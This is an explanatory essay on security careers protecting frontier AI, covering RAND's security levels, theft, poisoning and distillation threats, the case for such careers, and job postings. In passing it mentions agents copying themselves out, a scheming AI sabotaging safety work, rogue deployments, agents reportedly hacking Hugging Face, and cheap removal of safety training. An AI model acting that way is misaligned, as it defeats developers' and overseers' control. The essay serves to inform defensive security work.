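# Security careers protecting frontier AI

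## What has to be protected, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Like other technology companies, they have networks, offices and customer records to defend. They also own assets that few other companies have and that could do considerable harm outside their control. The people who protect these assets include software engineers, investigators, guards, chip designers and counterintelligence officers.

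Most of their shared vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation with long ties to national security work.

### What an attacker would gain

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. They cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a finished model. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training, and that the developer no longer has any say in who uses the model or for what. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and by 2024 RAND already knew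 of one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked permanently.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, such as a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data or a cheaper way of running the finished system. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief one model that is ready to run, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful and better behaved. Anyone who had stolen this method before publication would have gained an advantage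 in each later generation of models, but would have needed chips, data and good engineers to use it. Insights are therefore worth most to rivals who are already strong, or to someone who can sell to them.

Secrecy matters less for training data, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The worry is that an attacker could tamper with the data to make a model slightly worse in ways that are hard to notice, or to plant a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Thiergart used this possibility to answer the common objection that security will stop mattering once China has models as good as America's. She argued that a rival with equally good models has little reason to copy yours but may have a strong reason to slow you down, especially if AI has begun to speed up AI research. Her argument is based on incentives, and she cited no case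 of a rival doing this.

Internal agents are AI systems that a developer uses within the company for tasks such as writing code or running experiments. Some are more dangerous than any model on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on models that developers use internally, lists versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with access to the training systems. An attacker who takes control of such an agent gets whatever access it has. The agent may also cause trouble without an attacker. The essay warns that a model could try to copy itself out of the company, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise a likelier problem, in which a coding assistant that can read everything shows restricted work to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic plans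 to search its records for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Four of the list's nine categories are familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI; unusual routes into data or networks, such as eavesdropping; physical intrusion; compromised suppliers; and human intelligence, which covers bribery, blackmail and getting a spy hired. Some of these attacks cost very little. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

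Distillation, one of the AI-specific vectors, does not require access to the weights. The attacker sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were doing this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector would be for each class to use against an average technology company. If a class scored above 1 on a vector, RAND put the defence against that vector into the security level meant to stop that class. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

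| Level | Whom it should stop | What the attacker has | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's legitimate access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
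| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Confidential computing: hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights sit on a network with no link to the outside world, except when serving users |

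SL5 is worded more weakly than the other levels, as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. The upper levels also call for redundancy, on the assumption that a state will know of flaws that the defender does not. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

The security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others calling that unworkable. SL4 and SL5 therefore describe the attackers fairly clearly, but it is much less certain that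 the measures they list would keep those attackers out.

The scale's second limit, which news coverage tends to omit, is that it measures only protection against the theft or copying of weights. RAND left out the poisoning of training data, so a developer could reach a high level while a saboteur was altering what its models learn.

Even so, developers have adopted the vocabulary. Several publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, according to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical review of such policies. Zvi notes with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's February 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

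### Why knowledge is harder to confine than a file

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND applied the same method to algorithmic insights, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, and most of these involve watching or talking to people: drawing an employee out in conversation, learning from former staff, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, or conducting surveillance from inside or outside the building. The sixth is poisoned training data that causes a model to leak what it has learned about the company's methods.

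The physical difference between the two assets explains much of this. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a defender can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights themselves, so they can use it through software that doesn't give them access to the file. Neither defence works for an idea. Researchers have to know a technique to apply it, and a few lines of code may be enough to convey it. Participants in the workshop pointed out that even the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same idea usually also exists in documents, slides, messages and several people's laptops, and employees who leave take it with them.

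The experts rated exposed passwords, badly configured systems and indiscreet former employees as feasible routes even for amateurs, because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes.

The report proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement the protection of the weights, and a developer may choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The main tool is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up secrets so that few people know all of them. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5 nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, remote work on insights ends, and staff may face travel restrictions and live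 on site. This would be unusual for an AI laboratory, where much of the work is combining ideas from different teams.

Some of the experts with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted the value of soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought these essential for defending against states. Twenty people is a small sample, but the disagreement matters for hiring because the two groups would build rather different security teams.

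*Lock Down the Labs*, an earlier essay in Situational Awareness, argued that research insights need strong protection sooner than weights do. On this view, the theft of today's weights might not matter much in a few years, but today's research secrets are the basis for much more powerful future systems.

### Where developers stand

Few developers publicly rate themselves on RAND's scale, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for American developers, judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few might have some SL4 measures and that some were well behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* assessed companies individually and included a guess that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented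 SL2, but not xAI's claim that it could keep its critical model information from a motivated thief who had no state backing.

The 2026 estimates are a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from around mid-year, put frontier developers as a group at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run. Most recently, on 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's roadmap gives no security level, but its stated goal of strong protection against "most attackers" who try to steal weights is at least consistent with SL3.

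None of these estimates comes with a published method, and the latest relies on anonymous sources. But they come from people in different positions who roughly agree, so a reasonable working assumption is that the leading companies are at SL3 or slightly below it. That is an advance of perhaps one level in eighteen months. The next level is a much bigger step, because it means defending against a state's hackers rather than a criminal gang. RAND includes insiders among the threats that SL3 should stop, so a developer just below SL3 cannot count on stopping one of its own employees.

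SL5 is even further off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the home page of Thiergart's group, predicts that, on the present path, AI will automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity.

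### The kinds of job

Each step up the scale requires people with different skills. Job titles vary between employers, but the work divides into seven kinds. The table shows where each kind becomes important in RAND's 2024 security levels.

| Kind of job | What the person does | Where it enters the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Designs and builds technical controls: logins, permissions, encryption, the software through which staff use the weights | SL1, with basic access controls |
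| Detection and response | Watches systems for signs of intrusion, investigates alarms and removes intruders | SL1 in basic form; constant monitoring by SL3 |
| Insider risk | Works to prevent and detect theft, leaks or sabotage by people with legitimate access | SL3, with an insider-threat programme |
| Physical security | Guards data centres and offices, controls visitors, searches for hidden devices | SL2, with guarded data centres |
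| Offensive research | Attacks the developer's own systems with permission, to find weaknesses first | SL2, with outside testing; an elite red team at SL3 |
| Hardware security | Designs and checks chips and servers that enforce protection themselves, including confidential computing | Mainly SL4, where software alone no longer counts as trustworthy |
| Government security and counterintelligence | Investigates foreign spying, warns its targets, and vets people for access to secrets | SL5, which will probably require help from national security agencies |

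## The argument that security is among the most valuable safety skills

Most of these jobs exist at any large technology company. The idea that they are also among the best careers in AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and working lives.

### From a failed search to a priority career

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, but the following year it still had not hired one. Two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, explained why in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR means global catastrophic risk). Good candidates could run large teams elsewhere for six- to seven-figure pay, while Open Philanthropy was offering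 an unusual job with less prestige. It also knew too little about the field to judge applicants easily.

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states to attack leading AI projects with growing skill. A theft could let a careless or malicious group deploy very advanced AI first, or push everyone into a hurried race with less time for safety research. A good security team makes both less likely, so joining one could do a lot of good, provided the new member is better at the job than whoever would otherwise have taken it, or understands the dangers of AI better. They made a similar case for people who protect dangerous biological information. They estimated demand at the time at about 3 to 15 people, thought it would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and called a figure above 75 plausible.

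Demand grew faster than Zabel and Muehlhauser had forecast. In 2022, Anthropic's security team had two part-time members. By February 2024, when one of them, Jeffrey Ladish, gave a talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the team had a few dozen members and was due to double. One company had roughly matched the ten-year forecast in five years, though the comparison is loose because the forecast counted only jobs focused on catastrophic risk.

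80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, took up the idea and made information security a priority path in April 2023. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* placed it among the highest-impact careers the organisation had researched. People at AI companies had told its staff that these jobs were important and hard to fill, and anyone who failed to get one would still have a skill that employers wanted. The organisation's 2026 review, *AI security*, makes a bolder claim: "Many of the worst outcomes from advanced AI start with security failure." It says that for those well suited to it, the career "may be the best way" to have a social impact. The review drops biology and adds two kinds of work that hardly featured in the original argument, controlling AI agents and checking that countries comply with AI agreements.

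These endorsements are not independent of one another. Staff at 80,000 Hours commented on the 2019 post before it appeared, as did Ladish, who later contributed to an 80,000 Hours career review. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, employs the person who produced the best-known count of how few people work in the field. None of this makes the argument wrong, but agreement within a small circle is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, so it is worth taking the argument apart. It needs five things to be true:

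1. Many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI pass through a security failure.
2. Present protection is inadequate.
3. Few people work on the problem.
4. One more skilled person changes the outcome.
5. The work does little harm.

### Catastrophes that begin with a break-in

80,000 Hours gives four examples of disasters that follow from a security failure: a rogue state steals model weights and uses them for cyberattacks; terrorists get round a model's safeguards and design a virus; an AI quietly subverts the systems that monitor it; and a major power conducts a secret training run and sets off an arms race. In each case someone or something evades a control, so the claim holds, but partly because "security failure" has become a very broad term. A CISO, the executive in charge of a company's security, would recognise the stolen weights as a security failure, but many would call the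 secret training run an arms control problem.

The argument is most fully developed for theft. Ladish pointed out that most plans for aligning or controlling a dangerous model require its developer to be very careful, and that a group willing to steal one is less likely to be. Safety training is also cheap to remove. His organisation, Palisade Research, removed it from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. AI Lab Watch, which published the critical review of developers' security plans, argues that if rivals can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research, its developer cannot give safety much priority without falling behind.

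AI agents can break out without anyone stealing them, and this danger is no longer hypothetical. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) cites the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Security is necessary to prevent many of these catastrophes, but it is enough on its own for only a few. 80,000 Hours concedes that even a secure, well-behaved AI could become the object of an arms race or help whoever controls it seize power. A developer could also choose to release a badly flawed model that it believes is safe.

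The claim that protection is inadequate is easier to accept. The leading developers are at about SL3 or slightly below, so they cannot expect to stop a capable state. Ladish gave examples of what such states can do. Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose design had cost the United States more than $50 billion, by breaking into the less secure contractors first. They also took 22 million records from the agency that handles American security clearances. Even Lapsus$, which Ladish described as not far from a gang of teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia by tricking people.

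The case for hurrying is that developers need to start work on SL5 well before their models require it. Ladish suspected in 2024 that states had already stolen some weights, and that this had not been catastrophic only because the models were too weak. AI Lab Watch also judged that strong security was not yet necessary. But it thought that preparing for SL5 would take at least a couple of years at any bearable cost, while companies' published plans for powerful AI stopped at SL3 or SL4. Thiergart has also warned that developers are not on track even to have the option of SL5.

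### How few people work on it

The usual evidence that the field is neglected is a count by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, she estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced a handful of problems with existential risk in mind, and that their combined effort equalled that of 40 to 60 people working full-time. She listed the organisations involved and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. She called the investigation relatively shallow and thought she had probably missed independent researchers and unpublished work. The count was made after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, so it may be up to a year old.

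The table sets her estimates beside fears described in a follow-up, Multiplier's *Key problems in AI infrastructure*.

| Neglected problem | An outcome that people fear | Contributors (Chaver) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | Terrorists run a stolen model without safeguards and make a bioweapon | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | An insider plants a hidden trigger in a model that critical systems later rely on | 30–50 |
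| Controlling who can use a model, even after it leaves the developer | A state uses a stolen model in its weapons programme | 2–10 |
| Verifying what large computing centres are running | Governments want a treaty but cannot check on each other, so they keep racing | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from AI that nobody fully trusts | A scheming AI sabotages the safety work on its successor | 5–15 |
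| Detecting and stopping rogue deployments | A model runs without oversight, inside the company or elsewhere | 1–5 |

The rows add up to between 88 and 150, which fits her total. She estimated 150 to 200 people for securing critical infrastructure, but left it off her list of priorities because it already has money and attention.

Chaver's figure of 30 to 40 people for weights and algorithms seems to count only those making progress on the problem, for example by working out how to build SL5. It cannot include everyone who defends a developer's systems, because Anthropic's security team alone had a few dozen people in February 2024. The neglect argument is therefore much stronger for working on rogue deployments, where a person may have about four colleagues in the world, than for joining a developer's security team, where they will have plenty.

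A problem can also have too few people working on it because too few organisations exist to employ them. Chaver found policy research organisations ready to hire more staff, but thought that the organisations needed to turn their proposals into working technology often did not exist. She therefore wanted founders as well as engineers. 80,000 Hours sees the worst shortages in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and in people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning.

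### Whether anyone can keep a state out

Despite the title of his talk, Ladish called securing weights "one of the most tractable problems in the AI safety space". He argued that it requires no new scientific discoveries, unlike alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend. Modern phones already have chips that protect their secrets even if an attacker controls the rest of the device, and engineers could develop something similar for data centres.

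Ladish thought that money, time and a reason for companies to spend either were missing. He cited RAND's estimate that the research needed for SL5 might take five years, and guessed, without claiming to be well calibrated, that reaching it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this alone would fall behind its rivals. He expected developers to reach SL3, or perhaps SL4, for commercial reasons, but concluded that SL5 would need heavy government involvement. Governments have the best attackers to test the defences, and they can screen staff in ways that employment law forbids for companies. He did not want to leave the job to governments alone, since most of the best defenders work for technology companies and governments have abused powerful technology before. The problem is therefore tractable if the political obstacles can be overcome, but good security engineers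 cannot bring that about.

Other people think that keeping out a determined state is impossible, or would slow research so much that it isn't worth trying. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, calls them security doomers. He disagrees with them, but *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* presents their case fairly. An attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. Iran took great care to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it, in an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. AI companies depend on code and hardware from many suppliers. They also cannot simply require everyone to have a security clearance, because many of their essential researchers are not American citizens. Sceptics who have worked on high-security projects add that customers who ask for this level of protection usually refuse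 the isolation it requires and settle for something weaker.

Brundage's answer is to focus on protecting the weights and mostly give up on algorithmic secrets, which are too easy to pass on. A data centre could let questions and answers through while making it very hard for the weights to leave. He compares this with the private keys behind encryption on the internet, which would be worth billions to a thief. Companies routinely keep these keys safe while much of the world relies on them every day. He thinks it would be enough to make stealing a model much more expensive than rebuilding it.

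Brundage has the stronger argument about weights. The sceptics are right that no defence is certain, but making attacks harder has value even if some succeed. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also treats protection from states as a goal America could pursue. But giving up on secrets is a large concession, because if *Situational Awareness* is right that today's research insights matter more than today's weights, engineers can protect only the less important of the two.

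### What one more person adds

Zabel and Muehlhauser's advice applies only if the new recruit is better than the person who would otherwise be hired, a condition that enthusiasts for the career tend to pass over quickly. Bloomfield was franker in his earlier career review for 80,000 Hours, writing that many organisations have a security department mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and that it isn't unusual for its staff to realise they are having very little effect.

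A reader of that review asked why organisations with unusual worries could not hire ordinary professionals and explain the worries to them. The reply described a successful CISO at a large technology company who, on hearing what a leak of powerful AI might do to the world, recommended that AI laboratories buy cyber insurance. He was used to thinking about the company's survival, not about harm to outsiders. The reader wasn't quite persuaded and suggested that a consultancy could teach contractors what matters, so relatively few specialists would be enough. That is a good point, at least for routine work, but it is weaker for jobs that involve deciding which attackers to prepare for.

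A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show what the claim depends on. Suppose that, without its security team, a developer would face a 40% chance that a state steals its best model in the next three years, and that the team reduces this risk by a quarter, to 30%. If the team has 50 members and a new hire accounts for an equal share of its effect, or 2%, the hire lowers the chance of theft by 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

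The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Low value | High value | Effect of the hire, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft without the team | 20% | 80% | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Reduction due to the team | 1% | 50% | 0.008 to 0.4 |
| One person's share of the reduction | 0.2% | 5% | 0.02 to 0.5 |

The likelihood of theft matters least of the inputs, although people argue about it a good deal. It cannot exceed 100%, so even certainty of an attack would multiply the answer by only two and a half. The team's effect matters most because its range is fifty-fold, and it is also the input experts disagree about most. If the pessimists RAND interviewed are right, the effect is near zero against a top-priority state operation, though it could still be large against a criminal gang.

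A person's own contribution is tiny if an equally good applicant was waiting, and much larger if the post would have stayed empty, especially since attackers look for the weakest point. A senior specialist in a neglected area could plausibly contribute 25 times as much as a replaceable member of a big team, so an individual can learn very little from an average for "security careers".

A one in 500 chance of preventing the theft of a very dangerous model would be a remarkable result for a few years' work. But the calculation depends on the assumption that preventing such a theft is good for the world, which several critics doubt.

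### The harm that good security might do

Bloomfield thought a security career was safer than most technology jobs for anyone worried about doing harm, because preventing attacks generally makes the world safer even if the company being protected does not. The best-known objection is about racing, and *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, explains it. If the loser of a race to build advanced AI can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief lead and losing matters little. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, so both sides have more reason to race. The post presents this as a plausible effect and does not claim that it outweighs the benefits.

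In *Hot Take*, Jordan considers two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would have a commercial or military reason to pay for training one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AI with general human abilities could dominate everyone else.

The risk of theft evidently doesn't deter developers, who have invested heavily in models for years with fairly weak protection. Since they will build the models anyway, a secure lead at least gives the leader time that it could spend on caution, though it might not. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback plan for a world without a global pause, in which the more safety-minded companies get ahead and then "burn the lead" on alignment research until rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally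 the same as the openly nationalist plan, since both come down to accelerating because we are the good guys. *Situational Awareness* openly makes the nationalist case for security, warning that weak protection amounts to handing superintelligence to the Chinese Communist Party.

A security engineer protects a company's lead but does not decide how the company uses it, so the racing objection is serious at a company with no credible plan to slow down. It is much weaker against work on verification, where better security could help end a race. Two governments that distrust each other can limit AI only if each can check what the other's computers are doing, and Chaver found just 20 to 30 people working on that.

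Concentration of power is a related worry, which Chaver accepts as a reasonable argument against the field, along with the possibility that a rival who cannot catch up by stealing will attack instead. But security can also restrain the powerful. In one of Multiplier's scenarios, a government orders a laboratory to plant a backdoor in a model that the armed forces then use. The people who protect models from tampering would be well placed to notice, but only if they also guard against their own bosses.

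Security work at an AI company is often just a company protecting its property. Model weights are extremely valuable, and a developer would pay someone to protect them even if effective altruism had never existed. But Brundage points out that a theft the public never hears about may do the company no financial or reputational harm, even if it harms the company's users and national security. The company therefore has much less reason to invest in security than society does. This makes the altruistic case strongest for security work the company would not have funded itself, which by Ladish's reckoning is mostly the work needed to get beyond SL3 or SL4.

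Open models pose a harder problem for this argument. Multiplier notes that some leading models from outside the United States are free for anyone to download. If they are only a few months behind the best closed models, stealing a closed model gains a thief only those few months. Brundage replies that some weights will always be worth protecting because they cost billions, contain sensitive data or are used for sensitive work. That is true, but it would justify protecting rather few models. A better answer is that a lead of a few months could come to represent much more progress. AI Lab Watch imagines systems that make a developer's staff ten times faster but only roughly triple the pace of progress, because computing power is also a limit. A three-month lead would then be worth nine months at the old pace. On this view, the models used inside the company most need guarding, and protecting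 last year's public model is not worth much.

Finally, a superintelligent AI might get past any defence that people could build, in which case only its goals would matter. Chaver lists this objection too, and regards her shortlist as most important if dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has solved alignment. Security would then have to contain systems strong enough to do serious damage but weak enough for people to catch. Nobody knows how long this period would last. The objection is mostly right if it lasts only weeks, but over several years AI may do much of the remaining safety research, and good monitoring would be very valuable.

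### Whether to work for these companies at all

The argument so far assumes that people who care about safety are willing to work for an AI developer. Whether they should became one of the most heated disputes in the field in autumn 2026. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, arguing that competition makes every developer underinvest in safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic soon afterwards.

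On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter in *Transformer* under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He conceded there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies was failing to slow a dangerous race, and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He asked staff to consider whether they wanted to be part of the effort, and invited them to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

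Some people had held this position longer and more absolutely. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against ever working at a frontier laboratory, because its main product is research that makes AI more capable.

On 31 October, Alexander replied to the general view, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). He thinks it gives up the chance of a competent fallback for little or no improvement in the odds of a global pause. Carlsmith (2025) went in the opposite direction to Benton, announcing in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design its model's character. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours says that some safety, governance and security jobs at these companies may be among the best for reducing risk.

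Security staff are an unusual case in this dispute. A capabilities researcher who leaves may slightly delay the next model, whereas a security engineer's departure probably leaves it on schedule but less well protected. Even someone who thinks a developer reckless has reason to prefer that its models don't leak, which favours staying. But Bengio's complaint about shipping also applies well to security. Under a frontier safety framework, a team that delivers the required security also removes an obstacle to building or releasing the model. Its members can reasonably stay if they believe the company would otherwise go ahead with weaker protection, but if they believe it would wait, they are helping it go faster.

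A security specialist who finds Bengio persuasive can still work in the field without working for a developer. 80,000 Hours' list of places to work includes RAND, METR, the SL5 Task Force and the UK's AI Security Institute. Chaver considers a job at a developer the most direct way to work on these problems, but says that such jobs tend towards short-term, urgent tasks. She wants more people outside the developers to work on the protections that will be needed later. Their success would still depend heavily on whether developers could easily adopt what they built.

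## How many security people are wanted, and at what pay

Chaver counted people who already do this work. Job adverts give only a rough idea of how many more people employers want and what they will pay, because companies fill some jobs without advertising and leave some adverts up for more than a year.

### Half the adverts, on one job board

80,000 Hours runs a job board for work that it thinks could reduce large risks. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills required. A 2026 analysis of these tags found information security on 683 postings, or 18.7%, compared with 43% for research.

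At AI companies, by contrast, information security was the most common skill. The analysis grouped together Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, which had 645 of the postings. Of these, 314 (48.7%) were tagged information security, compared with 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. Anthropic had 253 of the 645 postings, but 45.5% of its postings were tagged information security, so it did not skew the result much. About two-fifths of the companies' security postings also had the software engineering tag, and about a sixth had the research tag.

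*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a later review of the evidence on hiring, puts the companies' share at "nearly a half", but it takes that figure from the same analysis, so it is not independent confirmation. The review also says that very few programmes train people for AI security.

The figure of one half is easy to misread because 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. In 2024 it cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work because it had lost confidence in the company's commitment to safety. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* listed only safety, policy and security jobs in March 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* had the same limit in November. A company might have 800 openings, including 30 in security and 30 in safety research. If a board lists only those two groups, half of the listed jobs will be in security, although security makes up under 4% of the company's openings.

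OpenAI's actual hiring is close to that. On 24 October 2026, its careers page listed 795 jobs, at least 29 of them (about 4%) on its security and corporate security teams. By the board's figure, security makes up a large part of the hiring that 80,000 Hours considers relevant to safety, but this does not mean that developers spend half their recruiting effort on it.

The 80,000 Hours job board can also undercount openings. On 11 November it listed 28 safety, policy and security roles at OpenAI, but less than three weeks earlier the company's own page had listed more than 28 jobs in security alone.

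The information security tag is also broad. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and a similar organisation, shows it on an Anthropic job leading enforcement against customers who use the company's models for cyberattacks. That work is useful, but it does not protect the models from theft.

The number of adverts may also differ from the number of vacancies, because a company can advertise one job twice or hire several people through one advert. It may also advertise continuously. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025), for example, first appeared in January 2025 and was still up in August 2026.

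Senior jobs are probably the worst covered. Only 6% of the 349 leadership postings in the analysis had the information security tag. But 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* explains that employers often tell the organisation they want people with decades of experience and may not advertise those posts publicly. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that developers don't need security leaders.

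### Openings on the developers' own pages

The companies' own job lists aren't limited to the board's selection, but they cover only the jobs open on a particular day. The table sorts the jobs by title into the kinds introduced earlier, with extra rows for jobs that fit none of them. It leaves out IT support, networks and similar work, which both companies list alongside security. The OpenAI figures are minimums.

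| Kind of job | Anthropic, 23 April 2026 | OpenAI, 24 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | 6 | 11 |
| Detection and response | 6 | 1 |
| Insider risk and personnel security | 1 | 1 |
| Physical security | 3 | 0 |
| Offensive research | 1 | 0 |
| Hardware security | 1 | 0 |
| Security for classified government programmes | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy engineering | 0 | 5 |
| Compliance, programme management and crisis planning | 5 | 5 |
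| Total | 23 | 24 |

The table's dates are six months apart, so it is a poor guide to which company was hiring more. Two of the leading developers each had about two dozen security openings. If the other large developers advertise at a similar rate, roughly a hundred such jobs may be open at any time. That is a lot compared with Chaver's estimate of 30 to 40 people making progress on protecting weights and algorithms, but very few by the standards of the cybersecurity profession.

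Most of the openings are for work that a company needs at the lower security levels. The table has only one opening in hardware security, which matters mainly from SL4 upwards. This fits Ladish's expectation that developers would pay for ordinary commercial security and underinvest in defence against states. The evidence is thin, though, because one advert can lead to several hires and Anthropic has since advertised for more hardware security work. Its *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026), first published in July, is for someone to attack the company's own hardware.

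The zeros for OpenAI also need careful reading. In October the company listed a cyber red team job, but under a team called Intelligence and Investigations. It has also recruited for insider risk under the title *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*.

Openings turn over quickly. On 7 March 2026, the security section of Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed 27 jobs, including IT jobs. On 23 April it listed 24, and only about ten of the March jobs were still there. The company had filled, withdrawn or renamed the others, so someone who finds nothing suitable one month has good reason to look again the next.

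### Protecting models or selling security

A search for "AI security jobs" also turns up many jobs that have little to do with protecting frontier models. Both companies sell AI tools that help customers find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and need people to build, sell and support those tools.

In October, OpenAI listed at least 16 jobs with "cyber" or "cybersecurity" in the title, none of them in its security teams. Eleven were product or customer roles, including a sales director and engineers in Singapore and Tokyo. Four dealt with misuse or dangerous capabilities, including one for a researcher on frontier cybersecurity risks. The last was for a data scientist.

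*Anthropic Jobs*, a page on a specialist recruitment site, shows the same mixture. In May 2026 it listed 23 openings at Anthropic as security jobs. Judging by their titles, 12 involved protecting the company and its models. The other 11 included work on software for customers, policy on cyber harms, investigations of misuse, and research into what models can do.

The skills overlap, and people can move between these jobs. But the case for security as a safety career mostly concerns the first group, and demand in the second depends on how well the products sell. The team named in an advert is a better guide to which group a job belongs to than the word "security" in its title, though an imperfect one. OpenAI's security team, for example, also includes engineers who handle lawful access, which usually means official demands for users' data.

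### What the jobs pay

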